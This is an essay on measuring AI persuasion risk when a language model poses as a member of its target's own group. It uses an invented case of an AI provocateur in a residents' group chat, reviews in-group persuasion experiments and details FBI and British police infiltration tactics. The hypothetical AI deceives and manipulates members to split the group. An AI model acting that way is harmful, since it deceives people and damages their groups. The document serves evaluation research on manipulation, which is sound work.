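# Measuring AI persuasion risk when the persuader poses as a member of the target's own side

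## What is being measured, and why the speaker's apparent side matters

AI persuasion research studies how far language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe, feel or do. In a typical experiment, researchers pick a position, a model argues for it in a conversation of a few minutes with a volunteer, and the researchers check whether the volunteer has moved towards it. Some AI developers, including Google DeepMind, publish such results alongside new models. It is unclear whether these experiments would detect a persuader who pretends to be on the volunteer's side and works on people who already agree.

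In an invented example, Nadia belongs to a residents' group that wants to stop the council from closing the town's outdoor swimming pool. Rob, a member of the group's online chat, is actually a language model run by someone who wants to break up the group. One evening, Rob thanks Nadia for her leafleting and agrees that the pool must stay open. Rob then says that the group should stop asking for a rescue plan and demand that the council leader resign, and that the members who have been discussing shorter winter hours with the council are sell-outs who ought to leave. The figures Rob gives about the pool's budget are all correct.

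This story could have differed in who Rob seems to be, which way the message pushes Nadia from her initial view, and what anyone measures afterwards.

Rob's apparent identity comes from the source cue, the information about who is speaking as distinct from the words themselves. Nadia's in-group is the group she counts as her own, and an out-group is one she counts as other or opposed. A same-side persuader is a message source that presents itself, truthfully or not, as a member of the target's own group, so a real neighbour making the same speech would also count. A provocateur is narrower than a same-side persuader and means someone who joins or imitates a group in order to push it towards acts or quarrels that damage it, as people did long before software could.

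A counter-attitudinal message argues against what the target already believes (close the pool, spend the money on the library). A pro-attitudinal message, like the one Nadia got, argues for going further in the direction the target already leans.

The result depends on what the researchers ask. If they ask Nadia whether the pool should stay open, she will give the same answer she would have given the day before, even though her opinion of the members who want a compromise may have changed a great deal.

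A test that leaves out any one of these can find no risk where one exists. If an openly artificial chatbot urges Nadia on, the researchers learn how she responds to encouragement from a machine, but not what membership adds. If the chatbot poses as a member but argues for closure, they learn how well dissent spreads within a group, but Rob never dissented. If they get the speaker and the direction right but ask only about the pool, they will find no effect.

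In everyday politics, a speaker's party and position are hard to separate because people mostly agree with members of their own party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by setting a chatbot's presented party and its position independently in conversations with 1,983 US adults. Varying one while holding the other fixed is hard to arrange with human speakers.

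### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rob is persuading, manipulating and deceiving Nadia, by the definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). Persuasion, the broadest term, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, which is benign, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation works by bypassing or degrading the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes false beliefs.

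El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) introduced these distinctions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* and conceded that they are hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

Rob deceives Nadia even though his arguments are honest and his budget figures check out, because deception doesn't require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of a lie, which requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception doesn't require any statement, only that someone intentionally cause a belief they know to be false. A person can do this by wearing a police uniform without being an officer, or by saying something true in a fake accent. Posing as a member works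 like the accent, because every claim Rob makes about the pool can be true and Nadia still ends the evening with a false belief about who has been talking to her.

Rob may not need to claim membership. Some philosophers extend the definition of deception to cases where the deceiver sustains a false belief that the target would otherwise have lost, and silence can be a means of deceiving. A model that lets people in a members' chat go on believing it is a member could therefore count as deceiving them. The person who set the model up supplies the intention, so we don't have to settle whether a language model intends anything.

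The false belief matters because Nadia reasons from it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts the existence of God but quotes Scripture to religious voters. The voters reason well, since they want a candidate who is like them and this one has given them an apparent reason to think so. Nadia likewise has good reason to give extra weight to a neighbour who would also lose the pool, but she would hear the call for a resignation quite differently if she knew what Rob's operator wanted. Gorin also argues that a person can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons, which the DeepMind definition does not allow. That dispute does not affect Rob's case, because a false identity is misrepresented information.

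Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main candidates into accounts based on bypassing reason (often by covert influence), on trickery and on pressure, and each has trouble with cases that another handles well. Peer pressure, for example, is usually obvious, which is a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden. Rob's message is an easier case than most because it hides its purpose, plants a false belief and uses Nadia's wish to stand well with the group to put pressure on her.

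That last element is easy to overlook when the persuader is an AI. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude ordinary peer pressure, reasoning that an AI system cannot belong to anyone's peer group, and use a looser "social conformity pressure" instead. This is reasonable for a chatbot that presents itself as a chatbot. But Nadia believes that Rob is a neighbour, so his disapproval seems to her like a neighbour's. They do list misrepresentation of identity, under deception, in their highest band of risk. They put appeals to similarity in the middle band, and only hypothesise that a model feigning shared interests would gain trust faster.

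So the definitions establish that Rob deceives Nadia, but not that the deception changes her mind. If the same message from an anonymous account would have persuaded her just as much, the false identity still wronged her but added nothing to the effect. The only way to find out is to compare the effects of the same message with and without the cue.

### Scales and scores

Persuasion studies commonly measure opinion on an agreement scale. A participant reads a statement and rates their agreement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The usual score is the signed shift, the average movement towards the stance that the researchers told the persuader to argue. Movement towards that stance counts as positive, whatever the participant believed at the start.

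Attitude extremity is the distance of an answer from the midpoint, |answer − 50|. The change in extremity is therefore

|after − 50| − |before − 50|

and it can differ sharply from the signed shift. Here are three invented participants, each talking with a model that argues for agreement:

| Participant | Before | After | Signed shift | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild opponent | 30 | 45 | +15 | −15 |
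| Supporter | 75 | 90 | +15 | +15 |
| Convert | 40 | 60 | +20 | 0 |

If half of a study's participants were like the opponent and half were like the supporter, the average signed shift would be 15 points and the average change in extremity would be zero, even though half the participants had become more extreme. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping participants by their initial position, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does by splitting them into prior supporters and others.

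The choice of formula matters when a participant switches sides. Kim and colleagues take the sign from the participant's starting side, so a move from 40 to 60 counts as 20 points of moderation. If the formula used only distance from the midpoint, the same move would count as no change. The two versions agree for people who stay on their own side of the midpoint.

Neither version works well for people who already agree, who are the people a same-side persuader is most likely to meet. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points, so even complete success looks like a small change. Nadia might answer 95 to "the pool should stay open" both before and after talking to Rob, while her answer to "the group should refuse any compromise on opening hours" rises from 55 to 80. A study would detect this shift only if the researchers had included the second statement.

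Comparing people's answers before and after a conversation is also not enough to measure persuasion. People answer a little differently each time, and those who gave a very high answer once tend to drift back towards the middle when asked again, with or without a persuader. Researchers therefore assign participants at random to either meet the persuader or join a control group. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them reflects the persuader's effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect as the difference in average post-conversation opinion between people a model had tried to persuade and people who had had no persuasive conversation.

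The meaning of a comparison depends on what the control group did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, control participants used the same chat interface to discuss a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, which removes the effect of chatting with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static cards that leaned to one side, so their figures show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Kim and colleagues compared their other conditions with an own-party chatbot that agreed with the participant. That is a sensible baseline for their purposes, since most political talk is like this. But it is also the condition closest to Nadia's, and a study that uses it as the baseline cannot show how far it moves people compared with no conversation.

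Efficacy is how much a model changes people, and propensity is how often it attempts to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not reliably predict efficacy. To measure raw capability, testers sometimes use a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some also replace the human participant with a simulated target, a language model playing the person to be persuaded.

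### Which harms

Rob could do harm in several ways. Nadia's opinions could become more extreme, or she could grow more hostile to the council and its supporters. She could also turn against her own group's moderates. This last harm is called within-group division, which means hostility towards moderates and rivals inside one's own group, or readiness to expel them. Rob's operator cares most about this division, which harms the whole campaign as well as Nadia.

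The standard measure of hostility to the other side uses a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. Affective polarization is warmth towards one's own side minus warmth towards the other, and it can change while opinions stay the same. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an own-party chatbot that disagreed with participants lowered affective polarization by about 3 points compared with one that agreed, and an other-party chatbot that agreed lowered it by about 5. Neither had a detectable effect on how extreme the participants' own positions were. A study that measured only policy opinions would therefore have missed the differences in affective polarization even on the day of the experiment, and they had faded a month later.

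Affective polarization can also miss division within a group, because it is the difference between two ratings. The drop after talking with the disagreeing own-party chatbot came mainly from people cooling towards their own party. Suppose Nadia first rates her own side 85 and the council's side 35, a gap of 50. After an evening with Rob, she rates them 70 and 30. She feels colder towards both sides and is ready to throw out half the committee, yet her affective polarization has fallen by 10 points, which counts as an improvement on the standard score. Detecting division within a group takes separate questions about the moderates, such as a thermometer for them alone or an item on whether they should stay in the group.

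Changes in Nadia's answers also can't capture one kind of harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the change is bad for the target, from process harm, which manipulation always involves because it fails to respect the target's ability to decide for herself. Even if Nadia ignores Rob completely, the model's attempt to manipulate her still counts as process harm.

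Extremity is not harmful in itself. Someone who answers 100 to "slavery should be illegal" has the highest extremity score on the scale. Nadia's group may be right that the council leader should go, and its moderates wrong, and a real neighbour who argued this passionately would be taking part in ordinary local politics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence among the field's difficulties, and a score based on distance from the midpoint cannot make that distinction. Rob is a problem because an outsider chooses where to steer the group and hides behind a member's name, so Nadia cannot take the outsider's purpose into account. The outsider could just as easily steer the group towards the centre. An evaluation that penalised every move away from 50 would flag honest advocates of a good cause and pass a hidden persuader who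 talked them out of it.

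## Experiments on messengers from one's own group

Social psychologists have compared insiders with outsiders as messengers since the 1950s. Most of their experiments find that people give more weight to their own side. The advantage ranges from about two percentage points in one laboratory task to a complete reversal of opinion about a welfare policy. However, very few of these experiments test persuasion in the direction that Rob pushes Nadia.

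### The same argument from an insider and an outsider

A group label could make a message more persuasive in two ways. People might accept a conclusion because a member of their group holds it, without considering the reasons. Or the label might make them pay attention, so that the reasons matter more than usual. Researchers can tell these apart by testing a strong and a weak version of the same argument. If people use the label as a shortcut, the weak version should persuade them about as well as the strong one.

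In *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*, Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990) gave students strong or weak arguments that seemed to come from a member of their own group or of another group. Strong arguments from the in-group persuaded people more than weak ones did, while the out-group's message had little effect whatever its quality. So people seem to have weighed the insider's reasons and mostly ignored the outsider's. In a second study, when the topic had little to do with the group, people used group membership as a shortcut and accepted the in-group's position about equally whether the arguments were strong or weak.

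Nadia's group exists only because of the pool, so by this account she would read Rob's message closely, and his accurate budget figures would help him persuade her. If so, the measured effect of group membership in a test depends on the quality of the arguments. An evaluator who paired an in-group label with weak arguments might conclude that the label hardly matters.

### Going along with the group

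Conformity experiments test a group's influence without any arguments. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch sat a volunteer among six to eight people who were secretly working for him, and asked everyone to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but on some trials the people working for Asch all gave the same wrong one. The volunteers also gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials, according to *The power of social influence*, which replicates the experiment.

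Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. In most, students sat among other students, but in 12 the majority came from an out-group. In the American experiments, people conformed less to out-group majorities, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The whole conformity effect was a little under one standard deviation. When Bond and Smith included all the countries and allowed for differences in cultural values, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. With only 12 out-group experiments, this is weak evidence in either direction.

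Experiments that directly vary the majority's identity are more informative. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) did this in *Knowing What to Think by Knowing Who You Are*, and Bond and Smith list it among the studies where people conformed more to an in-group. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, report the same pattern in a 2019 experiment with political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

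The difference can be tiny, though. In *Peer influence*, 24 participants made judgements about dots after seeing the estimate of someone from their own group or another one. The researchers had created the groups themselves, supposedly based on how people perceive images. Participants' answers matched an in-group member's on 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4%. They also said they trusted the in-group members more, so greater trust doesn't always lead to much greater influence. Groups that people join for a cause might have a stronger effect than groups created for an experiment.

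It is also hard to know how much of this is persuasion. Many of Asch's volunteers said afterwards that they knew the majority was wrong and didn't want to look foolish. This kind of influence could still matter to Rob's operator, since a member who goes along with a vote to expel the moderates helps to expel them even if she privately disagrees. But a test needs private answers to tell whether she changed her mind or only went along. Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the majority couldn't see their answers, but found no significant difference, although few of the experiments hid the answers.

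Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, argue that textbooks wrongly treat Asch's results as evidence mainly of conformity. His volunteers dissented about twice as often as they conformed, and about a quarter never conformed. They resisted even though the situation favored conformity, since disagreeing was embarrassing and people rarely have deep convictions about the length of a line. Jetten and Hornsey add that when people are in a minority on a social issue they care about, they barely conform, and some move further away from the majority. Capuano and Chekroun describe an experiment in which 170 students discussed torture in an online chat. Those with stronger moral convictions resisted the majority more, both in public and in private.

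In these experiments, conviction protected people from being pulled off their own side, so Nadia's commitment to the pool would probably protect her from a false member who argued for closing it. But Rob is asking her to act more fiercely on what she already believes. I don't think we can tell from the conformity experiments whether conviction helps her there, and it could easily make her more receptive.

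Whether the speaker seems human also affects conformity. In one experiment covered by Capuano and Chekroun's review, 78 New Zealand English speakers conformed more to people than to humanoid robots. In another, 163 people taking a general knowledge quiz conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that sounded robotic or communicated by text. An openly artificial persuader could therefore lose influence because it isn't human, as well as because it isn't a member of the target's group.

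### Party labels

In the experiments in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), the in-group was a political party. Liberal and conservative students read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any in the country, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report stated that 95% of House Democrats but only 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse, and it quoted a politician from each party.

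On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Once students knew the parties' positions, the contents of the plan had no direct effect on either group. A separate sample of liberals who weren't told the parties' positions did prefer the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31.

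Cohen found no sign that the effect arose because people saw the party label and stopped reading. In a third experiment, with conservatives, those who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, listed about as many thoughts and remembered about as many details. In a fourth experiment, Cohen traced the effect to how people understood the plan. The party's position changed the facts they assumed about it and the moral values they saw in it.

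The students also didn't notice their party's influence. They said that the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government had shaped their views, and rated their party's position as much less important. But they believed that other people, especially their opponents, would follow a party line. An evaluation therefore can't rely on the easy method of asking people what influenced them, since asking Nadia whether Rob's membership influenced her would reveal very little.

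Cohen's samples were small (72 students across eight conditions in the first experiment, after exclusions), and he chose students with strong views. His party cue also included both parties' positions. A liberal who learned that Democrats supported the plan also learned that Republicans opposed it, so the effect can't be attributed to the in-group alone.

The cases closest to Nadia's are those in which a party supported a plan that its followers would have leaned towards anyway. Since the generous plan went beyond anything that existed, Democratic support for it was, for a liberal, a call from their own side to go further. Cohen left this combination out of the second experiment because he expected the ratings to be too high already for the cue to raise them much. But the first experiment included it, and the second provides ratings from students who heard nothing about the parties, including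 a small group of 13 conservatives. Putting the two together gives a rough estimate of what a party's support added:

| Students and plan | No party information | Own party in favour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 4.75 | 5.22 | +0.47 |
| Liberals, harsh plan | 3.31 | 5.70 | +2.39 |
| Conservatives, harsh plan | 4.57 | 4.86 | +0.29 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 3.17 | 6.13 | +2.96 |

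A party's support added less than half a point when it pushed people the way they already leaned, and more than two points when it pushed them the other way. This comparison is crude because it is between different students, with only a handful in each condition. Limited room on the scale probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, since the averages of 5.22 and 4.86 are well short of 7. Surprise may explain some of the rest, as Cohen found that a party was more persuasive when it supported something out of character. If the pattern is real, the famous results about party labels probably overstate how far Nadia's own side could push her further the way she already leans.

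*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) made use of the fact that Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements during his presidential campaign on issues including abortion, guns, immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from their university, BYU. Some heard that Trump supported the liberal position on an issue, some heard that he supported the conservative one, and a control group heard nothing about him.

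Many people shifted toward whichever position Trump took. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew less about politics shifted the most. The last result conflicts with Cohen's finding that students who knew more about welfare followed their party as readily as those who knew less. Knowledge may have made no difference among his students because they were all committed partisans and had rated their own knowledge.

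Barber and Pope told conservative Republicans that Trump took the conservative position, so their own side was pushing them the way they already leaned. The study had far more participants than Cohen's. But Trump is a party leader, and people may follow a leader for reasons that don't apply to a neighbour in a group chat. A support-or-oppose question also can't detect when people who already support a policy move further in the same direction.

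In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader (Trump or Biden) disagreed. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the researchers found no evidence that it made the arguments meaningfully less effective. People seemed to take account of both as separate pieces of information.

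This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mackie and colleagues that an outsider's arguments had little effect whatever their quality. One possible reason is that the leader in the newer experiment only voiced disagreement, and the arguments didn't come from an opponent. If the effects of identity and argument add up in Rob's case, a lab could measure the effect of a model's arguments in an ordinary persuasion test, measure the effect of group membership in another, and combine the results. But if identity determines whether people take the arguments seriously, the lab has to test the two together.

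### A false identity in the field

The experiments described so far took place in laboratories and surveys, where people knew they were taking part in research. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) used accounts with invented identities to message strangers during their normal use of Twitter. This is the clearest precedent for testing a persuader like Rob, although the accounts sent a fixed message and did not use a language model.

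Munger found 242 white men who regularly used offensive language and had directed a racist slur at another user. He left 51 of them alone as a control group. The others all received the same reply within a day of using the slur, reminding them that this kind of language hurts real people. The sender appeared to be either a white man or a black man, and had either almost no followers or just over 500. To keep everything else equal, Munger used cartoon profile pictures with the same face and clothes, and changed only the skin colour and the name. Only three of the men accused the accounts of being bots.

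Only the white accounts with many followers had a clear effect. Over the next week, men who heard from them reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 uses a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. White accounts with few followers had no significant effect, and neither did black accounts with many. So sharing the men's identity wasn't enough without some sign of status. An evaluation that introduced its persuader as a group member, but gave it no history or reputation, might show no effect for the same reason.

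These estimates are imprecise because each condition had about 50 men. The reduction came from the 158 men whose profiles gave neither a name nor a photo. Among the 84 who gave at least one of these, no type of account reduced the use of the slur, and black accounts with few followers increased it. Munger had predicted that the anonymous men would be harder to influence.

The men hadn't agreed to take part, and Munger didn't tell them afterwards. His university's ethics board approved this. He argued that the reply was within the normal experience of using Twitter and that revealing himself to known harassers would put him at risk. It would be much harder to justify an experiment in the outward direction, with false friends encouraging the men to go further, which is probably one reason there is so little field evidence on that direction.

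Munger's follow-up, *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017), moved to party politics. The accounts shared the political identity of the Democrats and Republicans they wrote to, and Munger varied the kind of moral appeal they made. Because every account was on the recipient's side, the experiment can compare appeals but can't compare same-side messengers with outsiders. In both experiments, the accounts asked people to calm down.

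### When insiders get a harsher hearing

Membership can also count against a speaker. *The "Black Sheep Effect"* (Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens, 1988) found that people judged likeable members of their own group more favourably than likeable outsiders, but unlikeable members more harshly than equally unlikeable outsiders. A member's bad behaviour reflects on the rest of the group in a way that an outsider's doesn't.

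The black sheep effect would be a problem for a false member who argued for closing the pool. But Rob presents himself as more loyal to the cause than anyone, and he portrays the members discussing shorter winter hours as letting the group down. If Nadia comes to see them that way, the effect works in Rob's favour, because she may end up angrier with them than with the council.

People also accept criticism more readily from members of their own group. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *"It's OK If We Say It, But You Can't"*, showed Australians the same criticisms of Australians, attributed to either another Australian or a foreigner. People took the criticism better from the Australian and were more inclined to think the speaker meant it constructively. Likewise, Nadia's group would presumably ignore the council leader if he called their committee weak, but might listen to Rob.

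Of the research on human messengers covered here, these two findings are the most relevant to division within a group, but neither experiment tested whether a critic could turn people against other members. They measured what people thought of a deviant or a critic.

### Why like-minded groups move outwards

Group polarization is the tendency for people who lean the same way to hold more extreme views, on average, after discussing an issue together. If the members of Nadia's group started with an average of 70 out of 100 on whether the council leader should resign, a discussion might raise that average to 80 rather than just bring everyone closer to 70.

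In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied about 60 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They put people into small groups with others from their own city. Everyone privately recorded their views on a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, discussed the issues in their groups, and then privately recorded their views again. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Because the answers were private, people weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear.

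The study had no politically mixed groups for comparison, so it can't show how much of the movement came from being among like-minded people. As far as anyone knows, everyone in the discussions was sincere. The experiment shows how far a group's views can shift without outside influence, but a persuader posing as a member would have to add to that shift to have an effect.

There are three main explanations for polarization, and they have different implications for Rob.

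The first is that people hear new arguments. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members can think of support that side, and each member hears some they hadn't considered. If this is all that happens, it doesn't matter much who supplies the arguments. A chatbot that openly identified itself as one could have the same effect, and a conventional AI persuasion test would detect it as long as the researchers included people who already agreed.

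Another explanation is social comparison. People want to be at least as committed as the other members of their group, so they shift their own views when they discover that the others are more extreme than they thought. Rob could influence Nadia in this way only if she believed he was a real member, since she has no reason to keep up with a machine or an opponent. The number of apparent members should also matter, so a test with a single persuader could underestimate the combined effect of several false accounts.

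The last explanation is that people conform to a group prototype, which is their idea of what a typical good member thinks. The prototype can differ from the group's average because it also depends on whom the group is comparing itself with. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, therefore predicted that a group would become more cautious when facing a risk-taking rival, and that the same group would take more risks when facing a cautious one. New arguments alone wouldn't obviously produce this switch.

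If the prototype explanation is right, Rob may not need to argue for the resignation. It could be enough to keep everyone thinking of the council as the enemy, so that anyone willing to negotiate with it looks less like a proper member. A test in which the persuader only discusses the policy would miss this. It is less clear how much one person can shift a prototype by talking. In *Social Identity Self Categorization Communication of Group Norms*, a review of this line of theory, Hogg and Reid (2006) noted that researchers had not yet fully used the theory to explain the role of communication.

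All three explanations could apply in the same conversation. However, polarization differs from the damage Rob is trying to do. In Colorado, the members of each group also became more similar to one another. If everyone in Nadia's group became more extreme together, the group would be more united and have no moderates left to throw out. Rob's operator needs some members to become more extreme while others stay where they are.

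### Putting the speaker and the direction together

To find out what Rob's false membership adds, an experiment would have to vary whether the speaker is an insider while pushing people further in the direction they already lean. Most of the experiments have one of these features and lack the other:

| Experiment | Insider compared with outsider? | Push in the direction people lean? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
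| Asch-type experiments with out-groups | Yes | No, towards a wrong answer | Answers about lines |
| Cohen, first experiment | Yes, by party | Yes, in half the conditions | Approval of a welfare plan |
| Barber and Pope | No, Trump compared with no cue | Yes, for some people | Support for policies |
| Munger, racist harassment | Yes, by apparent race | No, towards restraint | Use of a slur |
| Colorado deliberation study | No, everyone was like-minded | Yes, through discussion | Private opinions |

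Cohen's first experiment is the only one in the table that included both an out-group label and a no-label condition. Liberals rated the same generous plan 5.22 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.75 when Republicans did. Most of that difference seems to come from the Republican label putting liberals off, since Democratic support added only about half a point compared with no label. That half-point estimate is itself less certain because it compares two separate samples.

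An evaluation therefore needs a version of the message with no group label as well as one from an outsider. Without the unlabeled version, researchers could mistake people's distrust of the other side for the influence of their own side. The evaluation also needs an ordinary member as the speaker, because a party's lawmakers and a president have authority that Rob doesn't. None of the experiments in the table asked about moderates within the group, so none could have detected Nadia turning against half of her own committee.

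## What the historical record of provocateurs shows

Governments have placed false members in real political groups, and official investigators later obtained some of the paperwork. Two especially well documented cases are the FBI's covert programs against American political groups from 1956 to 1971 and the British police officers who lived among protesters under false names from 1968. These records leave little doubt that Rob has human predecessors, but it is much harder to tell how much difference those predecessors made.

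### Informing, inciting and spreading distrust

In 1974 the sociologist Gary Marx published a study of agents provocateurs and informants, whom he considered a neglected kind of participant in social movements. An infiltrator can gather information, encourage illegal acts or spread distrust among members. One person may do all three, but each activity causes a different kind of damage.

Spreading distrust is a form of within-group division. Encouraging illegal acts is the closest of the three to extremity, but people's acts don't always match their opinions. Nadia could answer 100 to everything on a questionnaire and still never break a window at the council offices. Someone could also talk her into breaking one without changing any of her answers. A persuasion study that measures only opinions could therefore miss what a classic provocateur does.

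Gathering information needn't make a group more extreme or more divided, but informants find it hard to stay passive. The Church Committee, a US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, described one such informant in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). In 1973 the FBI recruited Mary Jo Cook to join a local branch of Vietnam Veterans Against the War. She was to report on the members and also to keep them calm, as a "voice of reason", which makes her case an example of hidden steering towards moderation. The FBI also wanted her to attend regional and national meetings, and she testified that she had to become an elected leader of the branch to do what it asked. She quit in 1974 after concluding that the group's work was lawful.

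Gary Rowe was an FBI informant in the Ku Klux Klan in Alabama from 1959 to 1965. His handler first told him to take no part in violence. But the FBI wanted advance warning of attacks, so it had him join the small squad that carried them out. He testified that he and other Klansmen had beaten people severely. When headquarters learned in 1964 that he had become a squad leader, it ordered him to step down or stop informing. It also told the local office that informants in violent squads must not direct, lead or instigate violence. Rowe's testimony later helped convict the Klansmen who murdered the civil rights worker Viola Liuzzo. He took part in the violence, but the committee's account doesn't show that he made the Klan more violent than it would have been without him.

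### The FBI's forged insiders

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for its secret actions against domestic groups it considered a threat. *COINTELPRO* (1976), the committee's report, draws on a staff review of more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents. Headquarters had approved 2,370 actions against targets that included the Communist Party, the Klan, the student left and Black organisations, among them the nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference. About 28% of the FBI's efforts were meant to set a group's members against each other or to turn potential allies into enemies.

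About four-fifths of the authorised actions against Black groups targeted the Black Panther Party, a revolutionary organisation based in California. A separate staff report, *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, describes many of them. Only some of the false identities were those of insiders. In 1969 the FBI's San Diego office sent the Panthers insulting cartoons that appeared to come from an enemy, a rival group led by Ron Karenga. But the office also wrote to Karenga, posing as a member of his own group, and suggested that he order reprisals against the Panthers. This letter seemed to come from an insider and pushed Karenga further in a direction he already leaned. Few of the laboratory experiments combine these two features.

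The longest campaign of this kind targeted the Panthers' leaders. In March 1970 the FBI set out to separate the followers of Huey Newton, then in prison in California, from those of Eldridge Cleaver, who was in Algeria. It sent Cleaver an anonymous letter saying that party leaders in California were trying to undercut him. Cleaver assumed it came from Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, and in response he expelled three of the party's international representatives. Over the next year, FBI offices repeatedly sent Newton and Cleaver complaints in the names of real or invented members and allies. In February 1971 Cleaver criticised the party's expulsions on television, and Newton expelled him. A month later, FBI headquarters declared the operation a success and began looking for new targets.

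Some Panthers had suspected as early as May 1970 that the CIA or FBI was writing the letters. This didn't protect them, because suspicion soon settled on their own members in Europe. Newton later became convinced that there was an informer at headquarters. Kathleen Cleaver, who was married to Eldridge, told the committee, "We did not know who to believe about what". A group that learns it has false members may start doubting the real ones, so even a truthful warning about infiltrators could create some of the distrust a provocateur aims to create.

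The FBI would push a group towards the extreme or away from it, as long as doing so split the group. In one forged letter, a supposed Black activist demanded an absolute break with white student allies. For at least two years, the FBI also sent out newsletters from a made-up socialist committee that attacked the Communist Party from the right. An evaluation that tested only for pushes towards the extreme would miss the newsletters.

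Other actions involved no political position. In San Diego, a real informant implied that a man who advised people about the military draft was working with the authorities. According to the field office, the other activists completely ostracised the man.

The FBI admitted to spreading division but denied promoting violence. According to the bureau's *Excerpts of Remarks Made by Assistant to the Director* (1975), a senator asked James Adams, a senior official, whether the FBI instructed informants to spread dissension. Adams answered that it had until the programs ended in 1971. He testified that none of the programs had contemplated violence, and that headquarters had rejected some proposals because they could have led to harm.

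The Church Committee found several memoranda in which FBI officials openly hoped for reprisals. Headquarters did turn down one threatening letter to a Panther leader, but the reason it gave was that the letter might break the law on extortion. The committee's staff concluded that senior officials had undoubtedly wanted violent confrontations and had condoned tactics meant to cause them, but they couldn't directly link any of these efforts to a particular act of violence.

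There is less evidence that informants urged violence in person. Bobby Rush, a leader of the Chicago Panthers, told the committee's staff that William O'Neal had insisted that armed Panthers retaliate against a rival gang that he said had shot one of their members. O'Neal later turned out to be an FBI informant. The staff had no confirmation of Rush's account.

These cases differ in who the speaker seemed to be, what kind of harm was involved and how good the evidence is:

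| Case | Apparent speaker | Closest kind of harm | Evidence of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons sent to Panthers in San Diego | A rival group | Hostility to an out-group | Clashes followed, but no proven link |
| Letter to Karenga | A member of his group | Illegal acts against an out-group | Conflicting accounts |
| First letter to Cleaver | Someone in the party, he assumed | Within-group division | Three expulsions |
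| Suspicion of the draft adviser | A fellow activist | Within-group division | Ostracism, according to the FBI |
| O'Neal's alleged call to retaliate | A fellow Panther | Illegal acts against an out-group | One unconfirmed account |

There is better evidence that provocateurs divided groups than that they made them violent. This may be because dividing a group is easier, but expulsions are also better documented, because someone announces them and gives a reason.

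### British undercover policing

In 1968, London's Metropolitan Police set up the unit that became the Special Demonstration Squad. Its officers joined political groups under false identities and often stayed for years. According to Brian, in *The #spycops scandal*, police deployed 144 undercover officers into such groups between 1968 and 2010. After a series of scandals, the government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015.

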